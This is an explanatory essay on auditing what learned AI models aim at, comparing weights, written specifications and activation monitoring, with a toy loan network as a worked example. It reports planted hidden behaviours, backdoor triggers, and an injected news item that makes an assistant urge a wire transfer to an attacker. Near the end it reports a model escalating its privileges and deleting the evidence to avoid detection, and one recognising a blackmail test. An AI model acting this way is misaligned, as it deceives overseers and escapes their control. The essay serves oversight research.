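# Auditing What a Learned Model Intends: Weights or Structured Specifications

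## Weights, specifications and audits of intent

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether an AI model has objectives that its developers did not intend. The models that auditors study are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on weights, a large set of numbers set by a training procedure. To find out what a model aims at, an auditor can study its weights or a structured specification, which is a readable, organised statement of what the model or its parts should do. The two can conflict, and researchers disagree about which is more informative.

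### How a network turns inputs into outputs

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The pattern of connections between neurons is the network's architecture. The architecture and weights together determine the output for every input.

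Suppose a bank uses a very small network to decide on loans. It has two inputs, income and debt, and two units in a middle or "hidden" layer. One hidden unit computes ReLU(income − debt) and the other computes ReLU(debt − income). The output is the first unit minus the second, and the bank approves the loan if the output is above 0. The network has six weights: 1 and −1 going into the first hidden unit, −1 and 1 going into the second, and 1 and −1 going from the hidden units to the output.

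For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, the first hidden unit computes 5 − 3 and passes on 2. The second computes 3 − 5, which is −2, and ReLU turns that into 0. The output is 2 − 0 = 2, so the bank approves. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 5, the hidden units give 0 and 2, the output is −2, and the bank refuses.

The six weights were the same in both runs, but the activations, the intermediate values a network computes for a particular input, were different. They were 2 and 0 for the first applicant, and 0 and 2 for the second. An auditor who records activations for the first applicant alone sees one hidden unit active and the other inactive. Reading the weights instead lets the auditor show that the output is income minus debt for every possible applicant, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x.

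That algebra is easy with six weights. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* defines a trained AI model as essentially a specific configuration of billions of them. Engineers store weights in arrays called weight tensors. In the loan network, the four weights into the hidden layer form one tensor with two rows and two columns.

### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

Training starts with weights that do the job badly and improves them in small steps. Suppose the weight from debt to the first hidden unit starts at −0.4 when it should be −1, and in one training example, income 5 and debt 4 should give an output of 1. The network's output is 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, which is too high. The training algorithm calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. With squared error and a step size of 0.01, updating only this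 weight changes it from −0.4 to −0.592 and lowers the output to about 2.63. Many such steps bring the weight close to −1 without anyone specifying what the weight is for.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train large models in stages. In pre-training, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months. They then fine-tune it on narrower data, such as a collection of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones.

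Fine-tuning can change every weight, but for a large model that is expensive. A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra weights, an adapter, that the developer adds to them. The most common kind goes back to *LoRA* (2021), a paper on "low-rank adaptation" which cut the number of weights to train in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion of them, by a factor of up to 10,000. A more recent paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), gives the formula in its usual form:

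W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is an original array of weights, which stays frozen. B is a tall, thin array and A is a short, wide one, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W₀ when the model is large. The rank r is the number of columns in B, and α controls how strongly the adapter acts.

The loan network is too small for an adapter to save anything, but it shows the effect of one. If B is the column (1, 0), A is the row (0, −1) and α/r is 1, the product BA adds −1 to the weight from debt to the first hidden unit and leaves the other three weights in the array unchanged. The first unit now computes ReLU(income − 2 × debt). For the applicant with income 5 and debt 3, both hidden units give 0, so the output is 0 and the bank turns down a loan it used to approve.

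Adapters matter to auditors partly because researchers use them to build test cases. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used rank-64 adapters to plant hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, in a language model with 70 billion weights. They then measured how often an automated investigator could identify these behaviours.

### Four kinds of structured specification

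The term "specification" covers several things that differ in how tightly they bind the network they describe.

A behaviour document is a developer's published text on how its model should act. For the loan network it might read, "The network approves an applicant exactly when income exceeds debt, and considers nothing else." The best-known real example is OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read and debate. OpenAI usually aims the text somewhere between the present and three months ahead, so in places it describes behaviour that current models do not yet show. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. Anthropic also uses the text in training, which gives it some causal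 influence on the weights but does not guarantee that the model came out as described.

Structural annotations are labels or contracts on the network's internal parts, such as "The first hidden unit carries the applicant's surplus, and the second carries the shortfall." Sometimes a developer attaches these labels after training. In a concept bottleneck model, the designer instead chooses a set of human concepts in advance and forces the computation to pass through them (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

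A formal input-output property is a mathematical statement that a proof can establish or a counterexample can refute. One such property for the loan network is that, for all incomes and debts from 0 to 1,000,000, raising income while debt stays fixed never turns an approval into a refusal. These properties can be very strong within their stated range. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a small network applies the standard card-number checksum correctly to all 10¹⁶ strings of sixteen digits. But such a property constrains only the network's outputs on the stated inputs, so two networks that work quite differently inside can both satisfy it.

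The remaining kind is a source program from which someone builds the weights. For the loan network, the program could be "Compute max(income − debt, 0), subtract max(debt − income, 0), and approve if the result is above 0", and a compiler would turn each step into weights. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, does this for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead had a language model turn a plain-language description into a Python program that sets every weight without training.

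A source program is much better evidence about its network than a behaviour document is about a commercial chatbot, because the network's weights are compiled from the program. Changing the program and recompiling it would change the weights, whereas rewriting a paragraph of OpenAI's Model Spec would not change the weights of any existing model. Source programs are also much harder to come by than behaviour documents. The largest of the 15 networks in the main suite of Bhattacharjee and colleagues has 194,618 weights, a tiny number by the standards of language models.

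### Designer's intent and the learned objective

The designer's intent is what a bank or an AI company wants its model to do. The learned objective is what the trained model actually aims at, in whatever sense it aims at anything. The two can differ because developers choose the data, the reward and the training algorithm, and the algorithm then finds some set of weights that scores well. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

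The standard illustration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

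The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same score on the training levels, so the training signal could not favour either, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), compared a trained agent with a crude policy that only moves or jumps to the right. The crude policy picked up the coin by accident 55.5% of the time. The trained agent beat it by only 3.63 percentage points, which may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

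This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong end. An incompetent agent would have got stuck or died, and its developers would have noticed. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same pattern outside games. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked a user for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

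Shah and colleagues count a model's behaviour in some setting as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The model need not desire the goal or even represent it internally. Philosophers disagree about whether real intent requires anything more, but this minimal definition is already useful. It also allows the same behaviour to be consistent with several goals at once, as it was in CoinRun before anyone moved the coin.

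Even then, a model may not have a single learned objective. The CoinRun agent combined a trained actor, which chose the moves, with a trained critic, which estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to see what each had learned. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned about the coin.

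Later work suggests that the problem is general and that it follows some patterns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may yield an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some on one object and most on two in turn. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in mazes unlike those used in training. Scores fitted to an agent's other choices predicted which object in a pair it would pick more often, and these predictions were right about 90% of the time, so the preferences were fairly coherent. Features of the first goal still influenced agents' choices after training on the second. The mazes are deliberately simple,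 but the results count against the assumption that a model just pursues whatever goal its developers last trained it to pursue.

An alignment audit looks for the learned objective because nobody can discover it by asking the developers. An accurate record of the designer's intent for CoinRun would have read "collect the coin", which would have wrongly predicted what the agent did next. Good behaviour in testing is not enough to establish the objective either. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) warns of systems that are "right for the wrong reasons", which pass their tests because they have learned what the testers want to see. OpenAI concedes a milder version of this point, that its own models can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

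### Three positions

A person who reads a network's weights may learn little about its purpose, even though the weights determine everything it computes. A specification describes a purpose plainly, but that description may be false of the network. The dispute is over whether an auditor should treat the weights or the specification as the main evidence about a learned objective, or rely instead on watching the network run.

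The first position is to audit the specification. The Interconnects newsletter article *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs* calls such documents "the correct abstraction for auditing current systems" because people other than researchers can read them and they are still specific enough to shape what a model does. The article is about documents that describe behaviour. The case for structural annotations is different and in some ways stronger, since someone can check what an annotation claims about a particular part. Supporters of either can add that quite different weights may produce identical decisions.

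Supporters of auditing the weights start from the fact that a network can do only what its weights allow. A loan network might have a third input that its documentation leaves out, and the weights would still show it. Until recently such audits were mostly a hope, since nobody can read billions of numbers, but language models have revived the idea. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests claims that language models can read raw weights, using small image classifiers, and notes that if they really could, "one could inspect a model's weights for hidden capabilities".

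The third position is to audit the running model by giving it inputs and studying what happens. Sheshadri and colleagues divide the tools for this into black-box tools, which only vary the prompts and collect the answers, and white-box tools, which read or alter activations. Reading activations and reading weights both involve looking inside the model, and Barez and colleagues count both as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. They differ considerably for an audit because activations depend on the input. Three of the white-box tools in *AuditBench* take their readings from a set of 50 general-purpose prompts, so a behaviour that none of those prompts brings out may leave no trace in the readings. Similarly, the second hidden unit of the loan network stays at 0 for every applicant whose income exceeds their debt.

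## The case for auditing a structured specification

Supporters of auditing the specification rarely state their argument in full. Its parts come from several different literatures, and people who hold one premise do not necessarily accept the others. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Many different weight settings compute exactly the same function.
2. Any one meaning involves many weights, and any one weight contributes to many meanings.
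3. The weights do not contain what the inputs and outputs stand for.
4. There are too many weights for people to read.
5. People can read a specification, keep versions of it, dispute it and check it.

Therefore, an audit of a model's intent should examine its specification.

The premises differ a lot in how secure they are. Premise 1 is a mathematical fact, while whether premise 4 holds depends on who or what does the reading.

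### Many weights, one function

The loan network computes ReLU(income − debt) − ReLU(debt − income). If an engineer swaps its two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the terms change order but their sum stays the same.

Suppose the engineer instead keeps the original order, multiplies the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weight by 0.1. For an applicant with income 5 and debt 3, that unit now computes ReLU(50 − 30) = 20 and contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the output, as before. The output stays the same for every applicant because ReLU(10x) = 10 × ReLU(x).

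| Version | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Outgoing weights | Activations for income 5, debt 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 10, −10 | −1, 1 | 0.1, −1 | 20, 0 | 2 |

The general rule is just as simple. A layer of n hidden units has n! possible orderings, so ten units already allow 3,628,800. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the rescaling for a single unit as

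(w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), for any α > 0

Here w is the unit's incoming weights, a is its outgoing weights, and b is its bias, a constant that many networks add before applying ReLU. Since α can be any positive number, even a network with one hidden unit has infinitely many weight settings that produce the same behaviour.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that reordering and positive rescaling are the only mathematically regular rules that preserve a given network's function at every weight setting. Each hidden unit removes one degree of freedom, so a network with S parameters and H hidden units has only S − H. For the loan network, that is 6 − 2 = 4.

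Some weight settings allow additional changes that leave the network's output the same. If the loan network had biases, an engineer could change it to ReLU(income − debt + 7) − ReLU(debt − income − 7) − 7, which still equals income − debt. This change works only because the two hidden units are mirror images of each other. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways such extra symmetries can arise, and shows that a non-negligible share of weight settings has none.

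Premise 1 is therefore true, but it is a weaker objection to reading weights than it seems, because an auditor can undo the known symmetries. One method is to rescale every hidden unit until its incoming weights have length 1, then sort the units by a fixed rule. All three versions in the table then have the same six weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes research that builds tools to ignore the order of neurons and treats collections of trained weights as data to learn from. Premise 1 does show that a single weight means little by itself, since the 10 in the rescaled network is no more important to the decision than the 1 it replaced.

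### What the weights leave out

Premise 2 is about how networks organise what they learn. No single weight in the loan network represents "surplus", because comparing income with debt takes all six weights. If the bank added a second output for the size of the loan, the weight from debt to the first hidden unit could affect both outputs.

*A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this complaint about networks that predict how connected objects, such as the parts of a drainage system, will change. When one network learns how each object behaves, how its neighbours influence it and how to correct errors, an auditor often cannot tell which of these caused a bad prediction. But research might overcome this difficulty, and methods for splitting weights into simpler parts already exist.

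The loan network illustrates premise 3. If we rename its inputs "price offered" and "cost", the same six weights describe a shop that accepts an offer exactly when it exceeds the cost. The bank wants to avoid lending to people who are too deep in debt, and the shop wants to avoid selling at a loss. An auditor could not tell from the six weights alone which business the network belongs to.

Researchers who ask language models to read weights have to supply this missing information themselves. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) gave a language model the weights of medical networks to diagnose, along with the clinical protocol that each network should follow and a table of the inputs and how their values were scaled. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) tested whether language models could recognise which of six shapes a small network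 represented. The prompt had to explain that the inputs were coordinates, define the shapes and state that an output of zero or below marks the inside of a shape.

This premise is weaker for chatbots. Their inputs and outputs are text, and an auditor with the weights usually also has the table that converts numbers into pieces of text. The auditor can then easily restore much of the missing meaning, although the system's purpose may still be unclear.

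Premise 4 is mostly arithmetic. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a foundation model as generally having at least a billion parameters. Someone who read one parameter per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to read a billion, and about 2,200 years to read the 70 billion in the model that Sheshadri and colleagues used to test auditing tools. Nobody proposes auditing a model that way, and the arithmetic does not apply to a program that reads the weights for the auditor.

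### What a written specification adds

The case for premise 5 comes largely from software engineering. In the talk *The New Code*, Grove (2025), an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues that programmers who generate code with a language model value the wrong thing, because they keep the code and discard the prompt that described what they wanted. Grove compares this to shredding a program's source code and carefully storing the binary, the machine-readable file compiled from it. In Grove's view, "it's the source specification that's the valuable artifact".

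Grove calls code a "lossy projection" of the specification behind it. Decompiling a binary turns it back into something like source code, but doesn't recover the original comments or well-chosen variable names. Even good code usually leaves out why a team wanted the program. Grove's talk is about code, but the point seems to apply even more strongly to weights, which never had comments or variable names.

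OpenAI's Model Spec, an example of a structured specification, is a collection of text files with a change log, so lawyers and policy staff can propose changes as easily as engineers can. Each clause has an identifier that points to a separate file of difficult prompts, which OpenAI can use to check whether a model's responses follow the clause.

Grove's analogy has a gap, though. A compiler translates source code by fixed rules, so the source is good evidence about the binary, but OpenAI has no fixed rules for translating the Model Spec into weights. Grove describes a looser process called deliberative alignment, in which a model answers difficult prompts, a second model grades each answer against the written policy, and training reinforces the answers with high grades. This pushes the model towards following the document, but high grades don't guarantee that it has learned the intended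 goal. The CoinRun agents also earned high scores in training, and they had learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin.

In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) give a different reason for wanting a specification. They define specification as turning human intent into something a machine can check, and they argue that interpretability research without it produces "data, not oversight".

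The main example is an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant reads the news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker publishes a news item containing hidden instructions, and the assistant drafts an email recommending that the client wire money to the attacker. A busy manager sends it. The logs clearly show the assistant's reasoning, but nobody has written a rule that the assistant may use news to inform a summary but not to recommend actions to the user, so the system has nothing to check the draft against.

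An auditor looking for unintended objectives needs a statement of what the developers intended, and this may be the best reason to include a specification in any audit. But the specification is then a standard for judging the model, not evidence of what the model has learned.

### Specifications that a system enforces

Some researchers want to put the specification inside the running system. Wang and colleagues do this for a world model, a program that predicts how some part of the world will change. They call their specification an executable structural contract. In simplified form, it computes each prediction as

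next state = Π[T(current state; S + N + B(R))]

S is a declared rule for how each object changes by itself, and N is a declared rule for how connected objects affect each other. R is an optional learned correction, and B limits its size. T applies the combined rules for one time step, and Π moves the result to a nearby state that the declared constraints allow. For a set of water tanks, S might describe leakage, N the flow through the pipes, and R whatever the engineers did not model. If the prediction for a tank fell below 0, Π would raise it to 0.

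Because the program records what each part contributes at every step, an auditor can trace an error to its source. Wang and colleagues planted six kinds of fault in a synthetic system, including missing connections and wrong delays. They tried a repair on each suspected part and compared how much the error fell. This method ranked the true fault first every time. Ranking parts by the size of their errors put the true fault first 33% of the time, and random ranking did so 10% of the time.

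The contract also performed well on real river data from the Potomac basin. Over a 254-day period with extreme floods, its typical error was 108 cubic feet per second, while the neural networks and a no-change forecast had errors between 892 and 3,007. In calm conditions, the no-change forecast was as good as the contract or slightly better.

Wang and colleagues write that "a model that is itself a free network cannot be audited", where a free network is one whose mechanisms nobody has declared in advance. In context, this describes a limitation of their own method, which traces errors through declared mechanisms and so cannot be used on a model that has none. It does not show that every other kind of audit must fail.

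*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that send emails, make payments or otherwise act on the world. An agent can only propose an action, by producing an "intent", a short structured record of the action, its target and the details. A separate program compares each intent with a written policy and decides to allow it, deny it or refer it to a person. It records the decision in a tamper-evident ledger before any approved action goes ahead.

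Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, motivates McCann's language. It implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will always stay within, say, its refund limit. Checking whether one proposed refund is within the limit is trivial, so the language requires every action to go through a check of this kind.

In a simulation with 200 refund requests, an agent produced 847 intents. The system allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. McCann could then replay the record with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, and found that the system would have allowed 89 of the denied intents.

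An "intent" here is a proposed action, which is much narrower than a learned objective. McCann acknowledges that the system does not govern what models intend in the sense used in AI alignment, and that it can let through a harmful plan if each step is authorised. For example, if the policy limited only the size of each refund, an agent could steal from the company by issuing many $400 refunds to an accomplice. Every intent would be readable and every check would pass, but the agent's purpose would not appear anywhere in the ledger.

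### Regulation through behaviour documents

The proposals closest to the argument's conclusion come from AI policy. The Interconnects article that recommended auditing through model specifications also suggested that governments could require them. The article distinguishes harm caused by a model's failure to follow its specification from harm caused by behaviour the developer chose. A developer could reasonably bear more liability for behaviour it chose, but outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of harm apart without a published specification.

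Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a newsletter article from October 2025, builds on this idea with a draft federal law. The law would require developers of widely used language models to publish their intended behaviours, alignment methods and any constraints they impose, along with an annex on how they treat children. It would not dictate what those behaviours should be.

The European Union already has a version of this policy in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code commit to giving the EU's AI Office a description of how they intend their most capable models to behave (Chan, 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*). The description must include the model's principles, how it should prioritise conflicting principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions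 it receives before a conversation starts). Chan argues that the description should be detailed wherever the details could significantly affect systemic risk. For example, "Do not help people obtain chemical weapons" leaves it unclear whether the model may give general facts about them.

These policies mainly get developers to disclose what they intend, whether to the public or to a regulator. The U.S. House of Representatives bill goes a little further by including developers' efforts to align a model with standards such as their own specification, but describing those efforts doesn't establish whether they worked. The America First Policy Institute also suggests that Congress could require such documents, but complains that the existing ones are not detailed enough to show whether a model's behaviour matches them.

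### Unchecked labels and enforced contracts

The conclusion could be false even if premises 1 to 5 are all true. The premises show that a specification is easier to use than a set of weights, but an audit of the learned objective also requires the specification to be true of the trained model.

OpenAI once released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users to an extreme degree, even though the Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. Grove counts this in the document's favour, because the mismatch gave people a clear basis for calling the behaviour a bug, and OpenAI withdrew the update. That is a real benefit, but an auditor who had examined only the document would have concluded that the model did not flatter people.

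Publishing more documents would not solve this. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan warns that without evidence of how well models follow their specifications, people may trust models that do not, and developers may respond to criticism by editing the document without changing the model. A developer who had given a model a secret loyalty would also be unlikely to mention it in the specification. Chan therefore wants developers to report test results for each behaviour in the document, as well as serious violations after release. This could backfire if developers make their documents vaguer so that their models appear to comply.

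Programmers have long had the same problem with comments in code. Suppose a function has the comment "returns the surplus, never below 0", but the code returns income − debt. For an income of 3 and a debt of 5, it returns −2. The comment is false, but the program runs normally because the computer ignores comments.

A type signature declares what kinds of value a function takes and returns, and in many languages the compiler rejects a program that breaks the declaration. If the signature specifies a number and the code returns the word "approved", the programmer finds out immediately. McCann gives the example of Haskell, whose types prevent ordinary functions from reading files or sending messages. The guarantee covers only what the signature states, so a function that mistakenly returned debt − income would pass, because the result is still a number.

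A structural annotation on a network can work either way. Suppose someone labels the loan network's first hidden unit "surplus" and an engineer then swaps the two units. Every decision stays the same, but the first unit now computes the shortfall, so the label is false. If the label is just a note in a file, nobody may notice. If the system compares the unit's activation with max(income − debt, 0) on every run, it will catch the error as soon as an applicant's income differs from their debt. So the changes in premise 1 are a problem for specifications as well as weights, at least when the specification describes internal parts and nobody enforces it.

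Wang and colleagues prove that their system always stays within its declared constraints, but they note that the declarations may be inaccurate or incomplete. In one experiment, they deliberately declared a spring to be 25% weaker than it was. The program followed the false declaration, and its predictions became less accurate. Adding the learned correction cut the error under normal conditions from 0.145 to 0.073, but the predictions then depended partly on a component whose mechanism nobody had declared.

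The same trade-off is much harder to manage in a chatbot. Wang and colleagues can enforce their contract because people wrote most of the model's mechanisms, and McCann can enforce a policy because it applies to proposed actions outside the language model. In a chatbot, almost everything an alignment auditor cares about happens in the learned part. OpenAI's test prompts check whether the model follows the Model Spec, but they only sample its behaviour and do not prevent it from breaking a clause in an untested situation. To use the Model Spec as evidence about the learned objective, an auditor must first show by experiment or proof that the model matches it, which requires examining the model.

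## The case for auditing the weights or the running model

An auditor can check a specification against a model by reading the model's weights or by running the model and watching what it does. The argument for reading the weights starts from the fact that the weights are what actually runs, while a specification is only a claim about them.

### A loan network with a postcode score

Suppose the loan network gains a third input, a whole-number score from 0 to 5 for the applicant's postcode. The score has a weight of 0.3 into the first hidden unit and −0.3 into the second, so the network computes

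output = ReLU(income − debt + 0.3 × postcode) − ReLU(debt − income − 0.3 × postcode)

This always equals income − debt + 0.3 × postcode. Nobody has updated the network's annotation, which still reads "compares income with debt".

For an applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 5 and a postcode score of 5, the first hidden unit computes 4 − 5 + 1.5 = 0.5. The second computes 5 − 4 − 1.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.5, so the bank approves a loan that the declared rule would refuse.

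An auditor who reads the weights can see at once that a third input affects the decision, and the bank's list of inputs identifies it as a postcode. An auditor who reads only the annotation has no reason to look further. A tester could miss the problem too, because the network breaks the declared rule only when an applicant's debt equals their income or exceeds it by less than 1.5. If every test applicant's debt is far from their income, all the decisions will look right.

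The weights also let the auditor calculate how often the rule fails. Suppose incomes and debts are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the six postcode scores are equally common, and all three inputs are independent. Among applicants with a postcode score of p, the share who get a loan against the declared rule is (3p − 0.045p²)/100, which averages about 7.1% over the six scores. The auditor needs no test applicants, but does need to know how the inputs are distributed among real applicants, which the weights don't show.

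### The weights as ground truth

Researchers who work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, put this view most directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a network's weights and its fixed functions, such as ReLU, as "the actual objects that are doing the computations". A popular alternative is to record activations and fit simpler functions that imitate how one layer's activations lead to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues object that these functions have a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to predict what the network will do on inputs unlike those studied.

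Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, think the weights are the natural place to look for a network's mechanisms, because training gradually "etches" the mechanisms into them. They also require the parts of a decomposition to add up to the original weights, not just to reproduce the network's behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave the same way.

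This argument seems decisive if the dispute is about what a network does. The loan network's annotation doesn't match its weights on the postcode, and the annotation is wrong. The argument is weaker if the dispute is about what the network is for, because a weight of 0.3 is equally consistent with a network that has learned to favour rich neighbourhoods and one that uses postcodes to predict repayment. Decomposition also assumes that a network's computation divides into separate mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

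### Hard to read with present methods

Supporters of auditing the weights argue that nobody can read billions of numbers, as supporters of specifications object, only because present methods are limited. On the podcast AXRP (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compared interpreting a model to reverse engineering a compiled program. The binary has lost its comments, as Grove's analogy suggests, but it still contains everything the program does, and security researchers routinely work out what malicious software does from the binary alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* similarly describes reading weights as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

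In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights. They regard weights as "structured repositories" of learned behaviour, and they cite earlier work that accurately predicted networks' performance from statistics of their weights. They acknowledge that predicting a single score is much easier than describing what a network has learned. The earlier findings also come from small networks, and they leave open whether the weights of large language models are as readable.

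Researchers have learned a lot about what happens inside neural networks, despite what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes as decades of conventional wisdom that models were inscrutable "black boxes". But Bushnaq and colleagues say that most of this progress concerns activations, with little on how the weights compute with them. Nanda has become less hopeful and, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, now thinks that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. Better methods may still make weights readable, but an auditor has to work with the methods that exist.

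### Inputs that nobody tests

The weights determine a network's response to every possible input, including inputs a tester would never think of. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Kabra and colleagues call activation-based methods "reactive" because an auditor has to supply the right input to see anything.

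Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how bad this problem can get. Imagine a model whose outputs match those of a safe model except when a trigger is present, and let ε be the probability that a random test contains the trigger. An auditor needs 1/ε tests on average to hit it once. To hit it with probability at least 1 − η, the number of tests m must satisfy

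m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε

If one test in a million contains the trigger, an auditor needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding it. With 10,000 tests, the chance is about 1%. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered at random. Real triggers, such as a date, are less arbitrary, so an imaginative tester might find one in fewer tests.

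Inputs that are rare in testing may be common in use. In one of Srivastava's examples, a developer tests a self-driving car on very few snowy roads, and then someone who lives in a snowy region buys it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how understanding a network's structure could let an auditor run far fewer tests. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the auditor knows from the structure that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests to establish this, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. If the auditor is wrong about independence and the three conditions always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

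Researchers at the center have made the general idea work in a simple case, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). They estimate a network's average output from its weights by passing a statistical summary of the likely activations from layer to layer, without running any individual inputs. Their method beat random sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. However, the networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing and had no objective for an audit to find.

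Even if this approach extends to trained networks, it may not tell anyone what a model aims at. The Alignment Research Center expects that an explanation of a network's structure could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophe.

Someone could also deliberately make the weights unreadable. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. Reading weights scrambled this way would be hopeless, so the center hopes to watch structure form during training. Cryptography is also a problem for testers. Kabra and colleagues cite work on backdoors that no efficient method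 can trigger.

### Watching the model run

Other auditors accept that the weights determine everything a model does but still prefer to run it. The weights give the model's dispositions, or how it would respond to any input, while the activations show what is active in it now. In the loan network, the weight of 0.3 lets the postcode affect a decision. The postcode has no effect for an applicant with a postcode score of 0. For an applicant with an income of 9, a debt of 2 and a postcode score of 5, it raises the output but doesn't change the decision.

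David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes "thought logging", which would keep a running list of an AI system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes, perhaps only those active at each moment. Existing tools are much cruder, but some already produce readable text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts" and presents a tool for translating them. One modified copy of a language model turns an activation into text, another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

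Such a tool may help explain why a model behaved well in a test. Anthropic put Claude in a simulation where it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In some runs, Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being in a test, but the tool's translation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An auditor who had read only Claude's responses might have concluded that it would behave equally well in a real situation.

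The same method can suggest why a model took a particular action. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The text translated from its activations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The weights alone could not have shown why the model did this on that occasion, because they are the same whether or not it has just deleted something.

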